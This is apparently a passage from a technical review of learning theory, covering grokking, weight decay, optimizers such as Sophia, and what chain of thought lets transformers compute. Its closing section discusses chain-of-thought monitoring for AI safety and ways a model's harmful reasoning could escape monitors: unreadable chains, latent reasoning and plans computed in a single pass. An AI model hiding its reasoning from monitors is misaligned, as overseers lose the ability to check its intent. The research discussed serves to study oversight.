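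*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) gives a counterexample to that conclusion. Each input to its model contains a faint signal, equal to the label times a small number ε, and hundreds of random numbers unrelated to the label. The model soon gets most of the training labels right by using the random numbers. It learns the signal through a product of two weights, uv, which grows slowly when ε is small. With 400 examples and 360 random numbers in each, the model generalized late without weight decay, and enough weight decay kept it from reaching 95 percent test accuracy.

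The weights in this model can grow during the delay. Learning the signal fully means εuv = 1, so for ε = 0.01 both u and v have to reach 10. The weights also grow with weak weight decay, which Truong and colleagues' conclusion would rule out. Their proof assumes that the training gradient has vanished once the network has memorized its data. Here the gradient hasn't vanished, because 360 random numbers can't fit 400 labels exactly.

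Lyu and colleagues did not claim that weight decay was the only cause of grokking. When they removed it from the modular-addition run, the network still generalized eventually, but its test accuracy rose gradually over training times from about 10^100 to 10^10,000, which they reached by increasing the step size as the loss fell. They also noted that label noise can cause grokking without weight decay, which Li, Tianhao Wang and Arora had already proved for a simple network, but that the transition is less sharp. Gning and Dohmatob define grokking by how long a model takes to reach a target accuracy, so their theorem establishes a delay, not an abrupt change. A long delay therefore doesn't require weight decay, but the sharp transition that Lyu and colleagues proved depends on it.

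### Sudden abilities in language models

Grokking is a delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, in one network trained on fixed data. People often bring it up when a language model suddenly acquires an ability, but the term "emergent abilities" usually refers to things a large model can do that smaller ones trained in the same way can't. None of the theorems above predicts how performance changes with model size.

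Delays during a single model's pretraining are a closer match, but they are hard to measure because pretraining repeats little of its data and has no separate training and test sets for each ability. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, worked around this with pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and sorted the pairs by whether the phrase carrying the grammar appeared word for word in that text. A model passed a pair if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability.

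In the 60-million-parameter model, accuracy reached 80 percent earlier on phrases that had appeared in the text than on those that hadn't. For five of the six grammatical patterns that met the criteria, in at least two of three runs, this lag was longer than random splits of the same sizes would explain. The smaller and larger models generally showed the same order. But the random splits matched only the sizes of the groups, so phrases common enough to appear in the text may be easier. The models had also probably seen the same rules in other phrases.

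Ziyue Li and colleagues had earlier reported grokking in the pretraining of large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each input. Muckatira and colleagues object that the group defined grokking by training loss alone, without held-out data, and tested the models' abilities only after extra fine-tuning, which might have produced some of the effect. Neither group tested Lyu and colleagues' mechanism. A direct test would be to change the starting scale α or the weight decay λ and check whether the delay changes as (1/λ) ln α predicts.

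Some jumps may come from the way people measure performance. Levi and colleagues proved that even linear regression can show a sharp rise in accuracy if an answer counts as correct whenever its error is below a small threshold. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that a steady improvement can look like a sudden emergent ability. For example, if a model has to get ten symbols right in a row and its errors are independent, raising its accuracy per symbol from 70 to 90 to 98 percent raises its success rate from 3 to 35 to 82 percent.

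This can't explain every case of grokking, since in the multiplication table the error itself fell sharply. But accuracy can also hide earlier progress. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31, with specially normalized training steps. Over a 7,500-step stretch, each network's test accuracy rose from zero to above 90 percent while its training loss varied by less than 8 percent. They also fitted a new output layer to the hidden features at each stage, using only the training data. That layer reached 90 percent test accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network did, so the features were good enough to generalize while the network's answers were still mostly wrong.

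## Other results on training, language models and chain of thought

### Movement after the training loss reaches zero

A network can keep changing after its training loss reaches zero. The many settings of the weights that fit the data perfectly can form a connected surface, and the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can push the weights along it. SGD is noisy because it bases each step on a few randomly chosen examples. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) works out where this noise moves the weights.

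Their main example is label noise, a random amount added to the label at each step. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and outputs uv, which should equal 1. Its perfect solutions include u = 2 with v = 0.5, and u = v = 1. If the step size is η and the output misses the noisy label by r, each step multiplies u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²r². Without label noise, the weights would stop at any perfect solution, because r is zero there, but the noise keeps them moving, and u² and v² slowly become equal. For a step size of 0.01 and label noise of ±1, the difference between u² and v² shrinks by 63 percent in about 10,000 steps. For a step size of 0.001, the same reduction takes about a million steps.

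Li and colleagues proved that the number of steps grows as 1/η² in general. An earlier analysis by Guy Blanc and colleagues covered only about η^−1.6 steps, too few for the weights to move far when η is small. Over the longer period, label noise steadily reduces sharpness, measured here by the trace of the Hessian (the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight). In the example, sharpness is u² + v², so it falls from 4.25 at the unbalanced solution to 2 at the balanced one. Both solutions give the same output, so a sharper solution isn't necessarily worse. Laurent Dinh and colleagues made a similar point about ReLU networks in 2017.

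Reducing sharpness helps in a regression task where only κ of the d inputs affect the label. The model gives each input the coefficient u² − v², with its own u and v. Low sharpness means a small sum of absolute coefficients, which favours solutions that use few inputs. SGD with label noise learns the task from about κ ln d examples, starting from almost any weights, while gradient descent in the kernel regime needs about d. For κ = 3 and d = 100,000, SGD with label noise needs about 35 examples, up to a constant factor. Even with 50,000 examples, the kernel solution's expected squared error is at least half that of always answering 0.

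A network that starts in the kernel regime can therefore fit its data early and generalize much later. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest this result may have been an observation of delayed generalization before anyone called it grokking. The theorem holds in the limit of small steps and gives the delay only in terms of its dependence on step size.

### Normalization and the intrinsic learning rate

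Many image networks use batch normalization, which standardizes each unit's outputs over a small batch of examples. Doubling the weights that feed into a unit doubles both its raw outputs and their spread. Normalization divides by the spread, so the final output stays the same. Weight decay therefore can't help these networks by shrinking the function they compute. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020) showed in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* that weight decay instead controls the speed of learning.

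Only the direction of the weights matters in such a network. A step of a given size turns a short weight vector further than a long one, and the gradient is also larger when the weights are small, so the direction changes at a speed of η/‖w‖², where η is the learning rate (the step size) and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Gradient steps are perpendicular to the weights and so lengthen them, while weight decay of strength λ shortens them. These two effects balance when the speed is proportional to √(ηλ).

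Li and colleagues called the product of the learning rate η and the weight decay λ the intrinsic learning rate. The starting weights and the initial learning rate affect the speed of learning only for roughly the first 1/(ηλ) steps, or about 20,000 steps when η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005. This temporary effect also explains why the error often rises gradually some time after the learning rate is cut. A tenfold cut initially makes learning ten times slower, but the weights then shrink until the speed recovers to about a third of its old value, which brings back some of the noise.

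In one experiment, they trained a small network on handwritten digits 500 times under each of three schedules. Once the schedules had the same intrinsic learning rate, their average training and test errors became almost identical. On CIFAR-10, networks with five random schedules for the first 500 passes through the data all reached about 95 percent test accuracy after switching to common settings. Another network started with a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1 and matched the usual accuracy after thousands of passes. In these experiments, a large initial learning rate saved time but was not necessary for good generalization, contrary to what many researchers had believed.

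The theory covers only the size of the weights. Li and colleagues also conjecture that a network's predictions settle into a stable distribution within about 1/(ηλ) steps, even though its weights keep changing. When they disturbed trained networks without changing ηλ, the recovery time was almost proportional to 1/(ηλ). In their main experiments, they had frozen the last layer so that rescaling the other weights would have no effect at all, whereas it does have some effect in an ordinary network. The product ηλ also sets the delay in Lyu and colleagues' theory of grokking, though for a different reason.

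### Language models with equal pretraining loss

A language model's loss never reaches zero, because the surrounding text rarely determines a missing word with certainty. This uncertainty creates gradient noise even at the best possible loss, without added label noise. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the zero-loss theorem to prove that this noise makes SGD drift towards less sharp solutions. The paper also tests whether models with the same pretraining loss are equally useful on later tasks.

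They generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss, and made models differ in three ways:

- Training continued after the loss had levelled off. As sharpness fell, accuracy on later tasks rose by 1.6 points on one dataset and 4.0 on another.
- Larger models reached almost the same loss as smaller ones, but linear probes on their features were 2.0 to 6.9 points more accurate.
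- An extra training objective made a model's features less useful without raising its loss much. On one task, accuracy was 83.1 percent, compared with 89.9 percent for a normal model, though their losses were 3.206 and 3.204.

A lookup table that gave the exact probability of every missing word had the lowest possible loss, 3.196, but a probe on its outputs was only 71.2 percent accurate on the same task. Predicting missing words as well as possible therefore doesn't guarantee that a model represents the text in a form that other tasks can use.

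Less sharp models generally did better. On another task, the deliberately spoiled model had a sharpness of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2 percent, compared with 8.0 and 55.7 percent for the normal one. But the extra objective could have changed both sharpness and accuracy without one causing the other. Liu and colleagues proved a direct link only for a one-layer transformer trained on strings of matching brackets. Their drift theorem covers SGD, but they trained the models with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

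Later work supports the first finding in ordinary language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters that differed only in the weight decay used in pretraining. Models with similar pretraining loss sometimes performed differently on later tasks, and a model with lower loss sometimes performed worse.

The evidence on sharpness is more mixed. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), methods that reduced sharpness helped models learn new material while forgetting less of the old, even when pretraining loss didn't improve. In a 1-billion-parameter model, directly penalizing sharpness late in pretraining reduced forgetting after further training on mathematics and general instructions, but not on music. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) tests whether lowering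 the learning rate raises sharpness. Two runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, one with the reduction and one without, had similar sharpness throughout. The runs lasted only 2,000 steps and used different data from the original model, so they don't settle the question.

### Sophia and the speed of pretraining

Curvature also affects how fast a model trains. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent reaches the minimum in the steep direction in one step, but each step covers only 1 percent of the remaining distance in the flat direction. With a step size above 0.02, it overshoots further each time in the steep direction. Newton's method divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature in that direction, so in this example it reaches the minimum in one step.

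Calculating all the curvatures of a language model's loss would take far too much computation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed Sophia, an optimizer that estimates one curvature for each weight, only every ten steps and from part of a batch. It divides a running average of the gradient by a running average of these estimates. The estimates add about 5 percent to the training time.

A curvature estimate can be wrong or out of date, and Newton's method can move uphill where the curvature is negative. Sophia therefore clips each weight's step to a maximum size. Where the estimated curvature is negative, it takes a step of that size downhill. The recommended settings clip the steps of 50 to 90 percent of the weights.

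Liu and colleagues reported that Sophia reached the same loss as AdamW in half the steps, and about half the time, on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. A 540-million-parameter model trained with Sophia matched a 770-million-parameter model trained with AdamW for the same number of steps.

Later comparisons have not supported a twofold speed-up. *No Train No Gain* (2023), an early test on other kinds of language model, ran into numerical failures when Sophia simply replaced the usual optimizer. In the most thorough comparison, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025, updated in October 2026), Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternatives, including Sophia, on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. None of the alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and those that adjust each weight separately, as Sophia does, were on average less than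 1.2 times as fast.

Wen and colleagues blame many of the earlier claims on poorly tuned baselines. For a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe doubled training speed, and they list the Sophia paper among those that used the recipe. In that paper, Liu and colleagues report searching for the best learning rate on their smaller models, so the two accounts don't fully agree. Three of the four people who made the new comparison also worked on Sophia, so bias against it is unlikely.

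The fastest methods in the comparison were Muon and SOAP, which treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. Their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. But in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) found both consistently better than AdamW on models with several billion parameters, trained on trillions of tokens. SOAP also uses information about curvature, which was the idea behind Sophia, and that idea has lasted better than Sophia itself.

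### What written steps let a transformer compute

A transformer, the usual design for language models, produces each token (a word or part of a word) by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel, so the number of steps the model can do in sequence depends on the number of layers, not the length of the question. This is a problem for tasks such as tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles, where the order of the cups after each shuffle depends on their order before it.

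*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can compute only what a fixed-depth, moderately sized circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can. Such a circuit can't determine whether a long string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones.

A chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before answering, removes this limit. Each written token becomes part of the input for the next pass through all the layers. For example, to find whether the string 1011 has an odd number of ones, a model can write 1, 1, 0, 1, where each digit is 1 if the count so far is odd and 0 if it is even. Li and colleagues proved that T written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates. Their construction uses one token per gate. The model uses the token's position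 to identify the gate and locate its inputs, fetches those inputs with attention, and computes the result in the rest of the layer.

A chain of thought adds almost nothing if its number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, because there are then so few possible chains that a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly found that a logarithmic number of steps adds little and a linear number adds more.

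In experiments on the cup-shuffling task, small transformers without a chain of thought were right about 20 percent of the time, no better than guessing among five positions. With a chain of thought, they solved the task. Chain of thought also led to large gains on two other serial tasks, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, especially for models with few layers. It helped less with modular addition, which a model can do in parallel.

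Li and colleagues also tested whether the gains came only from the extra information that a chain of thought gives a model during training. They trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without feeding them back as input. These models did worse on the serial tasks, so the extra sequential computation contributed to the gains.

The theorem proves that suitable transformer weights exist, possibly different ones for each input length, but it does not prove that training finds them. In the experiments, the models learned from correct chains that the researchers had designed by hand.

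### Shorter memory and fewer examples

Long chains of thought fill up a model's context, the amount of text it can take into account at once. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025), which Li coauthored, trained a model to delete finished work. The model marks the start of a subproblem, works on it, and then keeps only the answer. A model with just 25 million parameters and a context of 2,048 tokens solved 97 percent of Einstein's puzzles, which are logic puzzles about who lives in which house. The group also proved that this method can carry out any computation with essentially optimal time and memory. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combined the method with a separate memory store.

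In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) let a model call itself on a subtask in a fresh context. They proved that any computable problem can be split into subtasks that each need exponentially less active context than a single chain of thought would. Summarizing a single context can't match this in general. In tests on logical formulas and the game of Go, recursive models were more accurate on long problems while using small contexts.

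*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, including Li, 2025) shows that the number of worked examples a model needs to learn a chain of thought needn't depend on the chain's length. A single wrong token spoils the whole chain, but the model applies the same rule at every token, so each long chain also contains many examples of that rule. For the simplest method, which picks any rule that fits the examples, the paper's bound still grows with the logarithm of the length.

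In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Li, the sole author, removed this dependence without a penalty elsewhere. To get the whole chain right with probability 1 − ε, a learner needs on the order of

(D + log(1/δ))/ε

examples, where D measures how varied the possible next-token rules are and δ is the chance that learning fails. This is the same bound as for learning a single token. It assumes that one of the possible rules generated all the examples without error. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) describes Li's learning method as far from practical and looks for a simpler one. Neither result shows that gradient descent on a transformer learns this efficiently.

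### Whether hard reasoning has to appear in text

The limit on sequential steps also matters for AI safety. If a model can't do long reasoning in a single pass, it has to write some of it down, where people can check it for signs of harmful intent. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) defined a measure of the limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps, and they calculated upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models.

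The argument is weakest where it assumes that written reasoning is readable. Li and colleagues' theorem does not cover whether a person can understand the chain. In their own construction, the chain is a list of zeros and ones, from which a human monitor would learn very little. A harmful plan may also be simple enough to work out in a single pass, without writing any steps.

Changes in design could weaken the argument further. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that readable reasoning could disappear if developers change training rewards or adopt latent reasoning, in which a model passes internal numbers instead of words from one step to the next. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that their version of the measure has grown slowly in openly available models, mostly in line with the number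 of layers. They want developers to report it for new models, alongside direct tests of whether people can still follow the reasoning.
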